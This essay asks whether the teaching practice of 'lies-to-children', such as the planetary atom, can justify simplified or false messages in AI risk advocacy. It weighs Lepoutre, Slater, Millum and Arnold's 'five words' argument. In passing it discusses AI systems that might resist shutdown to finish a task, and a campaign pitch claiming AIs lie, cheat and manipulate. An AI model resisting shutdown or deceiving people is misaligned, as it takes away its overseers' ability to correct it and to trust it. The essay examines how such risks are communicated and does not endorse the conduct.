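# Lies-to-children and AI risk advocacy: can a simplified message be justified if the public never hears the correction?

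## What a lie-to-children is and how the analogy is argued

A lie-to-children is an explanation that a teacher knows to be false or badly incomplete but gives to beginners because it prepares them for a more accurate one. People who warn the public about complicated dangers simplify too. Some defenders of simple messages about the risk of catastrophic harm from advanced AI argue that if a physics teacher may say something untrue to a fourteen-year-old, a campaigner may do the same with a voter. But unlike the fourteen-year-old, who usually has more physics lessons to come, the voter may never hear from the campaigner again.

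### The planetary atom

The stock example of a lie-to-children is the atom. Pupils first learn to picture it as a solar system, with a heavy nucleus in the middle and electrons circling it on fixed rings. Ernest Rutherford supplied the nucleus in 1911 and Niels Bohr the fixed orbits in 1913. With this picture, a pupil can count the electrons on the outer ring, see why sodium gives one up and chlorine takes one, and learn elementary chemistry.

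In the 1920s, quantum mechanics replaced Bohr's model and its rings with orbitals. An orbital is a mathematical function used to calculate how likely an electron is to be found in each region around the nucleus. On the standard interpretation, an electron in an atom doesn't follow any path.

A university lecturer correcting the Bohr model of hydrogen can keep its energy levels but has to retract its orbits. Bohr's model and the quantum model both give the energy of level n as −13.6/n² electronvolts. In Bohr's model, hydrogen's single electron in its lowest state circles the nucleus at a distance of 53 picometres (trillionths of a metre). In the quantum model, the electron in that state could be found at any distance and in any direction, though 53 picometres is the most likely distance. Its orbital angular momentum is zero, so it isn't orbiting the nucleus.

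In *Educational Falsehoods*, the philosopher Maxime Lepoutre (2025) quotes Sindhuja Bhakthavatsalam's observation that schools still teach the planetary model of the atom and Newtonian mechanics, although scientists now consider both false. She adds that pupils learn the accepted theories late in high school, and in many cases only at college. Education researchers have studied whether pupils then give up the planetary model.

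### Where the term comes from

The biologist Jack Cohen and the mathematician Ian Stewart first discussed the idea in *The Collapse of Chaos* (1994), a popular science book. There they described myths as a way to pass on a culture's knowledge in a form that is good enough but not completely true. In *Figments of Reality* (1997) they went much further, arguing that the truth is too complicated for human minds, so any description a human can grasp must be some type of lie-to-children. Taken literally, the term then covers the quantum model of the atom as well as the planetary one, and every journal article as well as every campaign leaflet, so it can't be used to excuse one message and condemn another.

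Lepoutre's test for intentional falsehoods is narrower. It covers only cases where the speaker knows that a statement is inaccurate, could readily say something less inaccurate, and chooses not to. A teacher who draws electrons on rings meets this test, since the teacher could easily add that electrons don't really follow tracks. A physicist who presents the best model anyone has doesn't meet it, because there is no more accurate model to present.

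The phrase reached a large readership through *The Science of Discworld* (1999), which Cohen and Stewart wrote with the comic fantasy novelist Terry Pratchett. The book, as quoted in the Discworld & Terry Pratchett Wiki's *Lies-To-Children* entry, defines a lie-to-children as a false statement that "nevertheless leads the child's mind towards a more accurate explanation", which the child can appreciate only after being "primed" with the lie.

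To count as a lie-to-children, a falsehood has to point the learner towards a better explanation, and the learner has to need it to get there. Being simple or kindly meant isn't enough. The planetary model of the atom arguably meets both conditions, but the story that a stork brings the baby meets neither, because nobody needs it to follow an account of childbirth.

The definition leaves open whether the learner must ever reach the more accurate explanation. A lesson can lead towards quantum mechanics even if the pupil drops physics at sixteen. The passage after the definition suggests that the three writers had in mind a learner who does reach it, because in that passage teachers tell their pupils that they needed the lie so that they can now hear "why it isn't exactly true".

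Pratchett drew on both kinds of case. In *Weird Science*, an interview with David Langford for Amazon's British bookshop, he described students who arrive at university with excellent A-levels (the English school-leaving exams) and tutors whose first job is to show them that what they took for true is true only in a manner of speaking. These students receive both the simple version and the correction. Most people have no such tutor. Pratchett remarked that most people need just "enough" science, and that it reaches them in metaphors which cause trouble once they mistake them for the truth.

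Stewart has written for that second group as well. After Pratchett's death he told general readers, in The Conversation's *Five things Discworld will teach you about science*, that electrons surround the nucleus in concentric shells. He added "energy levels" in brackets after "shells". A reader who knows some physics will understand that the shells are energy levels, but other readers will probably picture rings around the nucleus.

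### Omission and distortion

Some simplifications do more damage than others. Kastens and Chayes (2011), a geophysicist and her fifteen-year-old daughter, distinguish "lies of omission" from "lies of commission" in their blog post *Telling Lies to Children*, and much prefer omissions. In their example of an omission, a teacher tells a primary class that the Moon causes the tides but leaves out the Sun, so a later teacher only has to add it.

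The other kind is a distortion, which a later teacher has to take back. Chayes remembered one from second grade, when her teacher told the class that you cannot subtract a large number from a smaller one. Students have to unlearn that rule a few years later, when they reach negative numbers. Kastens and Chayes write that the next teacher can say "there's more to it than that" after an omission, but has to say "that's not quite right" after a distortion.

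The line between omission and falsehood is less clear than these examples suggest. "The Moon causes the tides" leaves something out, while "the Moon alone causes the tides" is false, but a child who hears the first may well end up believing the second. Lepoutre treats a falsehood that a speaker implies as one the speaker has communicated, so some omissions would count as falsehoods. A single model can also contain both. The planetary model of the atom omits electron spin (a magnetic property that pupils can learn about later without unlearning anything) and gives electrons tracks that they don't have.

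Kastens and Chayes also think it is better to have a master plan. Education researchers use the term "learning progression" for a sequence of intermediate ideas between what a child starts with and what the curriculum aims to teach. In one progression on energy in the carbon cycle, pupils at level two think of a "vital force" that living things acquire, and they don't begin to think about energy as a scientist would until level three. "Vital force" is wrong, but its replacement is already planned. This is the part of the post closest to the 1999 definition, as Kastens and Chayes themselves noticed.

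### Whether the audience can tell

Kastens (2011), in *But should we call them "lies"?*, recounts with some discomfort an activity about sediment in a stream that she ran in an eighth-grade classroom. When a pupil asked what "velocity" meant, she wrote on the board that velocity means speed. She knew this was wrong, because velocity includes a direction, but the pupils had no way of noticing. Kastens suggests she could have reworded the question to use "speed" and skipped the definition, or at least opened with "This isn't the whole story".

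Those few words would have turned a non-transparent falsehood into a transparent one. Lepoutre calls a falsehood transparent when the wording or setting makes it plain that the statement isn't strictly true, and non-transparent when the speaker isn't open about its falsity and the audience is left to take it as true. "Velocity means speed" is still false with a warning in front of it, but the pupil now knows not to rely on it too heavily.

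Transparency also depends on the audience. A physicist who hears a colleague describe an idealised atom knows that the description is a simplified model, but a television viewer may take it as a report of what atoms look like. Lepoutre credits this point to the philosopher Corey Dethier. It means that reading a message's text is not enough to tell whether the message is transparent.

The distinction also helps settle whether "lie" is a fair word. Charles Carrigan, a reader of the first blog post, objected that approximations are not attempts to deceive, and that the word might feed public distrust of science. Kastens looked the word up and found two definitions. The phrase is accurate if a lie is any intentionally false statement, but on "shaky ground" if a lie needs an intent to deceive. Cohen called it a metaphor, and told Langford that a group of Swedes who missed the metaphor had nearly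 lynched him and Stewart over it. On the stricter definition, a teacher who says openly that a model is rough hasn't lied, but one who hides the roughness may have, even with the best intentions.

### From the classroom to the campaign

Advocacy groups, researchers who write for general readers, and some people who build AI systems send simplified messages about AI risk through adverts, videos, books, interviews and open letters. Most of these messages go to a mass audience of voters, viewers and readers who have no continuing relationship with the speaker. Legislators and their staff hear them too.

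Many of these messages are also issue advocacy, which aims to mobilise people for the speaker's goals. Lepoutre contrasts this with education, which serves the audience's own values first. In his medical example, the fact that a pill contains gelatin matters a great deal to a strict vegetarian's decision and perhaps not at all to someone else's, so a doctor who wants to inform a patient starts from what the patient cares about. Campaigners usually start from their own concerns. These can overlap with the audience's, since most people would like to avoid a catastrophe, but it is not obvious that a campaigner has the same role as a teacher.

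Stewart and Cohen, who coined the phrase, seem to have noticed something similar. Their *Figments of Reality* includes a comic dialogue among aliens, and the Times Higher Education review *Earthlings in ant country* (1997) mentions two of the characters, a Liar to Children, who is a teacher, and a Liar to Adults, who is a politician or priest. A joke is weak evidence, but this one does give the two jobs to different characters.

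Someone who thinks that the classroom does license the campaign needs an argument of roughly this form:

1. A teacher may tell beginners something that the teacher knows to be false.
2. Some feature of the teaching is enough to make this permissible.
3. Simplified public messages, including messages about AI risk, share that feature.
4. So it is permissible to send simplified public messages, even when they are false.

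The conclusion depends on the word "enough" in the second premise. If the feature justifies the teacher only in combination with other things that a campaign lacks, the conclusion doesn't follow. Carrigan rejects the first premise. He accepts that teachers must simplify, but thinks it "critically important" that they say nothing demonstrably false. The argument may be unnecessary for a message that only omits something, because such a message contains no falsehood to excuse.

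But if the first premise is right, at least three features could explain why the teacher does nothing wrong. The pupil may understand more, on balance, with the false model than without it. The correction may come later. Or the pupil may already know that school models are provisional. A well-run physics course has all three, so we can't tell which of them justifies the simplification just from the intuition that the teacher does nothing wrong.

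Separating the two requires an unusual case, such as a pupil who is about to leave school for good and a teacher who knows it. The teacher should probably still draw the planetary atom if the alternative is to teach nothing about atoms, which counts in favour of understanding on balance. But many teachers would feel some pull to add that real atoms are stranger, because no colleague will say so next year. That pull would be hard to explain if understanding on balance were the only thing that mattered.

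Suppose the message of a thirty-second advert is that AI "wants to stay alive". A careful version would be that a system pursuing a task might act to prevent its own shutdown, because it can't finish the task once it is off, and that researchers disagree about how likely this is. The advert distorts this by replacing a conditional claim about task completion with a survival instinct, and it doesn't warn the viewer that it has done so.

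If a teacher's simplification is justified because it improves understanding on balance, the advert might be justified too. A viewer who had never considered that shutting down an AI system could be difficult now has, and that gain could outweigh the mistaken idea about instincts, even if nobody ever corrects it. But it is hard to decide who should weigh the two, because a campaigner who already believes that the danger is severe will be tempted to count a frightened viewer as a well-informed one.

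If the later correction justifies a teacher's simplification, a simplified advert is justified only if the same viewers also get the careful version. A page of caveats on the campaign's website corrects only the people who visit it, and they may be a small and unusual part of the audience. It is also unclear whether a sincere plan to correct people is enough or whether the correction has to reach them. The same question applies to schools, because many pupils stop studying physics before they learn the quantum model of the atom.

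If a teacher's simplifications are justified because pupils know school models are provisional, then whether an advert's are justified depends on what viewers take an advert to be. People expect adverts to exaggerate, but that general suspicion doesn't tell them which part of this one is false, and viewers who discount all of it lose the true part too. A line on the screen admitting to the simplification would help, though it would make the advert less forceful. It would also make the falsehood transparent, meaning that viewers could recognise it as false. Lepoutre thinks much school teaching is already transparent in this way, and so doubts that the classroom analogy can justify falsehoods the audience doesn't recognise.

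## The case that informing the public is like teaching beginners

People who think the classroom analogy holds tend to argue from the limits of the audience. A fourteen-year-old has a few hours of physics a week and no calculus, and a voter watching an advert has thirty seconds. In both cases, someone who knows more has to choose a simplified version that fits those limits. On this view, there is no reason to hold the campaigner to a stricter standard than the teacher.

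### Nobody can tell the whole truth

Cohen and Stewart claim that any description a human mind can grasp is a lie-to-children, which can shift the burden of proof to a campaign's critics. If no speaker can tell the whole truth, a campaign does nothing wrong by failing to tell it, and its critics have to say which other simplification it should have used. Kastens and Chayes reached a milder version of this view about primary schools. They decided that it is almost impossible to teach science to young children without simplifying in a way that somebody could label a lie, so the task is to work out which simplifications do the least harm.

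The physicist Chad Orzel describes how simplifications continue into advanced physics. First-year university students learn Newton's laws, which fail for very small objects and very fast ones. Students who continue learn special relativity and the Schrödinger equation (the basic equation of quantum mechanics). Orzel counts these as lies-to-children too, standing in for general relativity and for the Dirac equation, which combines quantum mechanics with special relativity. If a simplification were permissible only when the learner ended up with the final truth, no physics teacher could teach. The voter and the physics graduate are both left with a simplification, although the graduate's is more accurate.

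This works as a reply to anyone who demands the final truth, but it doesn't account for some falsehoods being far more wrong than others. In the school form of Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration (F = ma). The force needed to speed up a car travelling at 30 metres per second exceeds ma by about 1.5 parts in a hundred trillion. For a particle moving at half the speed of light, the excess is about 54%. The formula is false in both cases, but only the second error is large enough to matter in practice, for instance when designing a particle accelerator.

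Teachers can also choose between simplifications of about the same length. One of Orzel's readers preferred F = dp/dt (force equals the rate at which momentum changes) to F = ma. Both equations give the same answers at everyday speeds, but students have to give up F = ma when they reach relativity, where F = dp/dt still holds and they only need a new formula for momentum.

Every description simplifies, but that doesn't justify a less accurate one when a more accurate one is just as simple. The advert that says AI "wants to stay alive" could say "AI may resist shutdown" instead. The second version is shorter, keeps some of the uncertainty, and doesn't attribute a survival instinct to the system. A campaigner who prefers the first version can't claim that the audience's limits made it necessary.

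The campaigner might answer that "wants to stay alive" gives viewers a picture, much as the planetary atom does, and that people remember pictures. This has some force, because orbitals are hard to draw for a fourteen-year-old. But a pupil who reasons from the rings gets the right answer about sodium and chlorine. A viewer who reasons from the survival instinct may wrongly conclude that an AI system which calmly says it doesn't mind being switched off is safe, even if it has a task to finish. (Lepoutre's separate defence of educational falsehoods rests on their overall effect on understanding, so it doesn't need the claim that the falsehood was unavoidable.)

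### Five words for thousands of people

A second argument is based on the size of the audience. Ray Arnold, who helps run the discussion site LessWrong, makes it in *You Get About Five Words* (2019) and credits the idea to Catherine Olsson. He asks how much detail a group can share if its members have to act together on it.

| People to coordinate | What they can share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 million words a year |
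| 10 | A couple of books, maybe 200,000 words |
| 100 | Several blog posts |
| 1,000 | One blog post |
| Thousands | About five words |

The first figure assumes speech at 100 words a minute, for three hours every working day. One listener can also interrupt, so the speaker can clear up any confusion. Ten people can read the same books, but the books may not address what confuses each of them. A hundred people won't all read the same books, so the speaker can rely only on a few posts that everyone has seen. With thousands of people, the speaker can convey only a slogan.

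Arnold warns that "all numbers are made up and/or sketchily sourced", and they aren't very reliable. He puts a book at 50,000 words, so 200,000 words is four books rather than a couple. The drop at the end is also suspiciously steep. If a blog post is a thousand words long, the allowance falls by a factor of 200 between a thousand people and "thousands".

Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post for LessWrong, asked why the number should be five instead of ten, and whether the limit begins at hundreds of people or at millions. He found no answer in the post or its links. But he accepted what he took to be its core claim, that a speaker who wants to reach more people can tell them less, because the additional people are less willing to work at understanding and can't ask questions.

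Better evidence comes from large companies, though it is still anecdotal. By one former employee's account, staff at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, thought further global outages were the biggest risk, while its vice-presidents talked only about moving fast. The vice-presidents feared that if they asked for both speed and reliability, people would use each as an excuse for neglecting the other. Management later switched the message to reliability. That case supports the claim that big groups can absorb only one message at a time, but Azure's employees were still there to hear the second message, and a campaign often can't count on its audience staying that long.

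In a follow-up, *You get about.… how many words exactly?* (2026), Arnold proposed a mechanism. People can hold roughly four to seven "chunks" in working memory, and a listener with no special motivation gives a message one moment of attention, so the message has to fit within that limit. Filan objected that a chunk can be much bigger than a word, and Arnold agreed that five chunks could be more than five words. Arnold remains fairly confident of the practical lesson but is much less sure of the mechanism.

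The follow-up's most useful point for defenders of simple messages is that listeners shorten a message when they pass it on, usually to make room for a point of their own. Arnold's example is "ML-based superintelligence would kill everyone" (ML is machine learning), which others shorten to "AI will kill us" or "AI doom". So a speaker can't get a careful message to a mass audience simply by refusing to shorten it, because somebody else will shorten it, probably with less knowledge of which parts matter.

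One commenter on the follow-up gave an example from Poland, where a songwriter adapted a Catalan protest song and added a warning that people who fight oppression can become oppressors themselves. Polish protesters took up the song and more or less skipped the warning, which frustrated him. Arnold was thinking of a slogan from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. An article had argued that the movement needed people with particular rare skills more than it needed extra money. Readers remembered that the movement was "talent constrained", concluded that any reasonably talented person could get a job there, and were upset when they couldn't.

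These cases show that a speaker should plan for the message to be shortened, but they don't show that the short version has to be false. In Arnold's example, the original describes what a particular kind of system would do, and the shortened version is a prediction about what AI in general will do. A careful speaker would try to prevent that distortion, and Arnold himself advises communicators to choose ideas that stay useful as they lose detail. One reader of the original post cut his Covid advice to five words, "Outside, social distance, wear mask." A later lesson could add plenty to that without taking anything back.

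Arnold also thinks that a speaker can use the five words to get people to look for more. A slogan that does this is closer to a first lesson, although how many people follow it up is an empirical question. The argument applies only to large audiences. A campaigner who briefs a legislator's aide for an hour is at the top of Arnold's table, with about 6,000 words, and can't use lack of space as an excuse.

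### Unfamiliar simplifications

Orzel's ladder of simplifications comes from a blog post about a change of textbook. His physics department had switched its introductory course to *Matter & Interactions*, and some colleagues worried that the new book wasn't entirely accurate on certain topics. Orzel replied that the traditional treatments weren't either. Everyone in the department had learned and then taught the old simplifications, so those felt "familiar and comfortable", while the new ones were unsettling.

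He then applied this to a dispute among science bloggers over "framing", which means presenting science in terms chosen to suit the audience, such as describing climate change as a threat to public health. Opponents often objected that framing meant lying about science. Orzel thought the alleged lies were lies-to-children, which are common in science education, and that the critics were objecting to simplifications they weren't used to telling. If he is right, a scientist who objects to a campaign's account of AI may do so because its simplifications are unfamiliar, and may have long ago stopped noticing the ones in textbooks.

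That is a good reason for critics to check their reactions, but an objection that begins in unfamiliarity can still be correct. Orzel conceded that his colleagues might be right that the new book confuses students. To find out, someone would have to compare what students misunderstand after each book. A campaign message would need the same kind of comparison, which could equally show that the familiar simplification was bad all along.

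Orzel hedged the comparison, suspecting that the framing dispute was mainly about differing goals and only partly about unfamiliarity. This caveat matters more for campaigns, which may want support for a particular law, than for two textbooks on the same subject.

Orzel's example of how a bill becomes law in the United States supports the analogy better. Children learn that somebody proposes a law, Congress debates it, both houses vote and the president signs. They hear nothing about subcommittees, lobbyists or filibusters. Orzel says this is enough for them to start functioning as citizens, and that they can learn more when they are ready. Many never do, and vote for the rest of their lives with the simple version in mind, but hardly anyone would say that the teacher wronged them.

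So it seems too strict to require that people eventually hear the correction to every simplification. But the simplification in this example is almost entirely an omission, since the debate and the votes do happen. The example therefore makes it easier to defend a campaign message that leaves things out, but does little to defend one that says something false.

### How AI risk communicators defend simple messages

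*KISS AI Safety*, named after the engineers' maxim "Keep It Simple, Stupid", objects to using with the public terms such as "instrumental convergence" (the tendency of very different goals to call for the same intermediate steps, such as avoiding shutdown). The post instead offers a four-sentence pitch, which begins with the claim that big companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build machines smarter than us. According to the pitch, nobody understands how the machines work, and the evidence so far is that they lie, cheat and manipulate. If that doesn't change, it concludes, we will lose control of our future or all die.

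This is a defence of plain language. The author presents the pitch as true and doesn't claim that a false statement would be acceptable. The evidence that the pitch works is the author's own experience of trying it, including on non-technical people. *The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay* ("Yud" is the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky) warns that merely simplifying and shortening an argument's text can be a trap, though its author hasn't rigorously tested any messages either.

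The post comes closest to defending a lie-to-children when it discusses *The Terminator*. AI safety people are often quick to say that the danger is nothing like the film. The author would rather use the film, since the public already has the idea of people losing control of powerful machines, and then correct a few details, such as that there would be no robot skeletons and the machines would more likely create a supervirus. This is good teaching in conversation, because the same listener hears the comparison and the correction within a minute. An advert that used only the comparison would also leave viewers with the film's idea that the machines are hostile.

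The author also claims that climate change is harder to explain, and challenges readers to describe the greenhouse effect in four sentences. A commenter did it:

- Carbon dioxide lets visible light through but blocks infrared.
- The Sun's energy arrives mostly as visible light and leaves the Earth mostly as infrared, so some of it stays.
- The Earth warms until it gives off enough extra heat to restore the balance.
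- The water in a sink with a partly blocked drain rises in the same way.

A climate scientist would want to add that carbon dioxide also gives off infrared, but that mostly extends the explanation. The commenter had unintentionally given a good argument against the idea that a complicated danger needs a false summary.

The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* also tells people to skip the jargon. Its two-sentence core message is that many experts believe we will soon create AIs far smarter and more powerful than humans, and that there is a "good chance" we won't be able to control them. The Center's wording attributes the forecast to experts and presents the loss of control as a chance, all in 36 words. The KISS pitch takes 51 words and ends with an unhedged "we will". It covers more, including the money and the evidence of bad behaviour, but the comparison suggests that hedges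 needn't take much space.

Another guide for people who explain AI risk to the public goes further and puts conveying the broad idea far above perfect accuracy. Its example is an argument with a flat-earther, in which it is enough to say that the Earth is round and unhelpful to insist on "oblate spheroid". That is sensible advice, but "round" is imprecise rather than false, since the Earth's radius is only about 21 kilometres, or 0.3%, greater at the equator than at the poles. As worded, the principle could also excuse an advert that attributes a survival instinct to AI, which the example does not support. The guide is stricter about sound bites. It warns that others will cut everything into clips, so it advises communicators to keep their caveats close to their claims.

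Some communicators choose a different subject. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking to people directly about extinction won't build the civil society movement that AI policy needs. According to the summary in the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, the researchers tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that public concern rises more when messages are about harms closer to home, such as lost jobs. A message about jobs can be true, so it may not need to be justified as a simplification for beginners. It also doesn't fit the teaching analogy well, because a viewer who learns that AI could take her job isn't much better prepared to follow an argument about losing control of AI.

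## The case that the analogy fails without a later lesson

A simple argument against the analogy is that pupils get a later lesson to correct what they were taught, but voters don't. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because philosophers who have asked why schools may teach false science mostly give other reasons, and at least one applies even to a pupil who never takes another science class.

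### Why schools may teach false science

The philosopher Matthew Slater notes in *How to Justify Teaching False Science* (2008) that teachers knowingly teach false theories, although most people think schools should teach only what is true. Slater thinks he can resolve this conflict only partly, by changing what science lessons are for. False theories have no obvious place in lessons meant to give pupils a stock of facts, but a discarded theory can be a good example in lessons meant to help them understand how science works as a human activity. For instance, Bohr assumed that an electron's angular momentum comes only in fixed steps, and physicists who wondered why went on to develop the wave model of the electron.

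By Sindhuja Bhakthavatsalam's account, Slater also rejects three easier justifications for teaching a false theory. He doesn't think schools can defend it by its social usefulness, or merely by pointing out that the modern theory is much more complicated. He also doesn't think they can treat theories as tools whose truth doesn't matter, because schools teach plenty of cosmology that most pupils will never use. A campaigner who says that the public must act soon and that the real argument is too hard is relying on the first two of these justifications, social usefulness and complexity.

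Slater's own justification doesn't help the campaigner much. A pupil can learn from Bohr's model how scientists replace their theories only if she knows that they replaced this one, so Slater recommends teaching false theories as false. A campaigner who followed this advice would have to say in the advert that its message is false.

Bhakthavatsalam is more permissive. She thinks Slater gives too few positive reasons for teaching false theories and adds several, including that working scientists use false models all the time, such as frictionless planes. The reason that matters most for campaigns is that a false theory can give partial understanding. In an example she borrows from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, a child who thinks humans descended from today's apes is wrong, but she understands evolution better than a child who thinks they descended from butterflies. Similarly, a pupil who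 learns that an atom has a small positive nucleus with electrons around it has learned something that is still part of the current model. Bhakthavatsalam adds that this pupil has some understanding of the atom even if she never gets any further, which counts against the view that only the later lesson excuses the earlier one.

Bhakthavatsalam thinks that learning goals should decide when and how teachers disclose that a theory is false. If a class is studying how scientists revise their theories, the teacher should say that the theory is false. If pupils need to reason with the theory for a while, saying so early may stop them taking it seriously, and the teacher can tell them afterwards. For a rough grasp of the atom, she suggests "It is something like what the theory says." Her argument is philosophical, as she says, so it doesn't establish that waiting helps pupils learn. But her suggested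 wording is short enough for campaigners to use too.

### Why Lepoutre rejects the school comparison

Lepoutre wants to defend some undisclosed public falsehoods, so the school comparison would have been convenient for him. He turns it down, for three reasons:

- Many teachers present a false theory as false. They might begin Newtonian mechanics by saying that Einstein's general relativity has replaced it.
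- Teachers who don't say so at the start often intend to reveal it later, for example when they explain why physicists needed a new theory.
- Partly because of these habits, pupils may come to expect that school theories aren't always strictly true. They then have grounds to doubt even a theory that comes without a warning.

If he is right, pupils recognise many school falsehoods as false, or at least the teacher can foresee that they will. Schools then provide little evidence that falsehoods help people who don't recognise them. But he doesn't conclude that undisclosed falsehoods are wrong, and he goes on to defend some of them.

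Lepoutre's evidence about teachers is thin. He cites Slater for the claim that many of them disclose the falsity, and Bhakthavatsalam for the claim that others plan to reveal it later. But both sources recommend these practices, which doesn't establish what teachers usually do. Kastens, for example, told her eighth-graders that velocity means speed and gave them no warning.

In *Why I Teach My Students Things that are Incorrect* (1999), the physics professor Stanley Haan writes that he used to add disclaimers to statements such as "mass is conserved", but concluded from his students' journals and exams that the disclaimers usually just confused them. He now says that he is teaching models, spends class time on what a model is, and wants students to leave knowing that what they learned isn't the "final word".

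Haan does disclose, which supports Lepoutre, but doing it well takes him class time. A campaigner with a thirty-second advert might have time only for something closer to the disclaimers that failed. Haan also sees a danger in saying only what is safely true. If a teacher says only that electrons are bound to nuclei and that atoms have various energy states, both statements are correct, but students may learn empty words or attach them to a model they invent themselves. An advert that says only "AI poses risks" could have the same result if viewers imagine robots from films.

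A statement isn't transparent just because the speaker plans to correct it later. A pupil who is told on Monday that electrons travel in rings, and on Friday that they don't, may have believed a falsehood for four days. So critics who want campaigns to warn that a message is simplified are asking for something different from critics who want campaigns to correct it later.

### Caricatures and myths

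A distortion can also be harmless enough to need no warning or follow-up. Walsh and Currie (2015), in *Caricatures, Myths, and White Lies*, ask when philosophy teachers may distort the history of their subject. Their main case is the division between rationalists and empiricists, which still organises most undergraduate courses on early modern philosophy. Rationalists such as Descartes thought that reason alone could supply important knowledge, while empiricists such as Locke traced knowledge to experience. Walsh and Currie think this division fails to capture the period's intellectual history.

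Walsh and Currie distinguish two kinds of distortion. A caricature improves students' understanding of the past, or at least does it no harm. A myth undermines that understanding, even if it has other benefits, such as helping students learn philosophical skills. They conclude that making myths is unjustified.

They base the distinction on Michael Strevens's account of idealisation in science, on which a good explanation can misdescribe things that make no difference to what it explains. A physicist explaining why halving a gas's volume at a fixed temperature doubles its pressure can pretend that the molecules never hit each other, because those collisions don't affect the result. But she has to include their collisions with the walls, which produce the pressure.

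The advert that says AI "wants to stay alive" does badly by this standard. An explanation of why an AI system might resist being switched off has to give the system's reason for resisting, and the advert gets that reason wrong. That looks more like a myth than a caricature. Gaining new supporters wouldn't justify it either, since Walsh and Currie don't let other benefits make up for the damage to understanding.

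A campaigner might reply that this is too strict for an emergency. A history lecturer loses little by avoiding myths, while the campaigner may believe that millions of lives depend on getting people's attention. That could be a good argument for lying, but it has little to do with teaching, because it would apply equally to a lie that taught the audience nothing.

### Whether a correction would be enough

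If a campaign could reach every viewer again with the careful version, it would have something like the teacher's next lesson, but campaigning and teaching would still differ in other ways.

Consent is one of the weaker objections to the campaigner, because most pupils are in school only because the law requires it, while a viewer can usually skip an advert. But the school has other adults' permission. Parents can read the textbook and education authorities can review the syllabus, so adults who recognise a simplification can object on the pupil's behalf. A campaign, by contrast, usually chooses its simplifications in private. Someone who buys an introductory book about AI is more like a willing student than either the pupil or the viewer, because she has asked for an introduction.

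The teacher also has a duty to the pupil that the campaigner doesn't have to the viewer. The teacher is responsible for what the pupil understands at the end of the year, and if she leaves, the school finds a replacement. The campaigner has the ordinary duty not to mislead people, but her special obligations are to her cause, her colleagues and her donors. If her organisation runs out of money halfway through the plan, nobody has to finish the viewer's education.

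Teachers and campaigners also want different things from their listeners. Taber (2017) writes in *Beliefs and Science Education* that science teaching "is not about persuading students to believe things". A pupil who can use the planetary atom to work out why sodium reacts with chlorine has done what the teacher wanted, whether or not she believes that electrons orbit in rings. A campaign, by contrast, succeeds only if enough people accept its conclusion.

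This difference also affects the correction. A lecturer loses nothing by replacing electron rings with orbitals, but a campaigner may lose some supporters by telling them that AI has no survival instinct and that researchers disagree about the danger. So even a campaigner who sincerely plans to correct the message has a reason to postpone it. This is true even if she and her audience share values, because people who agree that a catastrophe would be terrible can still disagree about how likely it is.

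Timing seems more important than any of these. A pupil mostly uses the planetary atom to answer exam questions, but a viewer may sign a petition the same evening. Suppose 1,000 people sign after seeing the distorted advert, and 700 of them would have signed after seeing the careful version. The other 300 signed because of the distortion. If the campaign hands the petition to a legislator in May and sends out the correction in June, those 300 may then have accurate beliefs, but the legislator will still have their signatures. The campaign could avoid much of this by sending the correction in April and letting people withdraw their signatures.

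Votes and donations are harder to take back. Voters can't change their votes after an election, and most charities won't have a simple way to refund donors who change their minds about the argument.

Some school lessons have this problem as well. A teacher might tell fifteen-year-olds that one dose of any illegal drug causes addiction. Her pupils may be offered drugs before they get next year's more accurate lesson. If they discover the exaggeration for themselves, they may also stop believing her true warnings. She seems more open to criticism than the physics teacher, even though both can count on a later lesson. This suggests that the correction should arrive before the listener has to make a decision that depends on the false part, rather than just eventually.

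### What changes when the listener is an adult

*Lying To Our Children* (Joseph Millum, 2024) offers a way to explain why decisions matter so much. Millum is writing about parents, but he first asks what makes it wrong to lie to adults and then what changes with children, so the comparison can also be made from children to adults. He finds three kinds of reason against lying: its consequences, the breach of trust, and interference with autonomy, a person's ability to make her own decisions.

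Autonomy grows most clearly with age. In one of Millum's examples, Ana gets cash from Bernardo by telling him that she is collecting for lung cancer research, when she really wants the money for a holiday. Her lie stops him from deciding for himself how to use his money, and confessing the next day without repaying him doesn't undo that. Young children can't yet make many of their own decisions, so a lie takes less autonomy away from them. It takes away more as they get older, and Millum thinks that parents should tell adolescents the truth even in some cases where they expect a bad decision.

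On this account, a lie interferes with a person's autonomy when it affects a decision she has a right to make. This helps explain why teaching a fourteen-year-old the planetary model of the atom seems harmless. She is old enough to make many decisions, but none of them are about the paths of electrons. A voter considering a law on AI does have a decision to make, and a false account of the danger bears directly on it.

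Trust is less straightforward. Millum thinks that a breach is worse when:

- it implies more ill will
- discovering it would force a bigger rethink of the relationship
- the relationship is closer
- the subject matters more to the person deceived

Closeness makes a parent's lie, and probably a teacher's, worse than a campaigner's. A well-meaning campaigner also shows little ill will. But the campaigner's message is about whether the listener's family will survive, which matters enormously to her. Millum also thinks there is no breach where nobody presumes honesty, as in a game that involves bluffing. People presume less honesty from an advert than from a scientist who signs an open letter, so the same false sentence would be a worse breach coming from the scientist.

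The evidence on the consequences of being lied to comes from children and doesn't settle much about voters. In an experiment by Chelsea Hays and Leslie Carver, a researcher got some children to come into a room by falsely promising them a bowl of sweets. Children aged five to seven who had heard this lie were more likely than those who hadn't to cheat at a game afterwards and to lie about cheating. The lie made no difference to how preschoolers behaved. In other studies, primary school children who heard stories about liars tended to regard those who lied to help others as trustworthy. If adults judge similarly, finding out that a campaigner had misled them would do less damage as long as they believed the campaigner meant well.

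Millum's rules for weighing consequences are more useful here. He counts foreseeable harm to other people but mostly ignores benefits to the liar, because he thinks people generally shouldn't wrong somebody for their own gain. So a campaigner can't count extra income for her organisation. She can probably count a lower risk of catastrophe, because the viewer would benefit too, and Millum accepts that a large enough benefit can outweigh an interference with autonomy. But he also requires that there be no morally better way to get that benefit. If an accurate advert would work about as well, the size of the disaster doesn't justify a false one.

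School lessons can have a civic purpose, just as campaigns do, so that purpose can't be what makes falsehoods acceptable in a school but unacceptable in a campaign. Lepoutre points out in a footnote that many philosophers of education think schools should prepare future citizens to take part in democracy, including by discussing public questions with others, and that some apply this to science lessons in particular. Orzel's example of how a bill becomes law also fits, because children learn the simple version partly so that they can vote one day.

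But the reply addresses only the purpose. A school prepares a fourteen-year-old for votes she will cast years later, after she has heard from other teachers and read other books, while a campaign may want an adult's vote next Tuesday. The school also isn't supposed to tell her how to vote.

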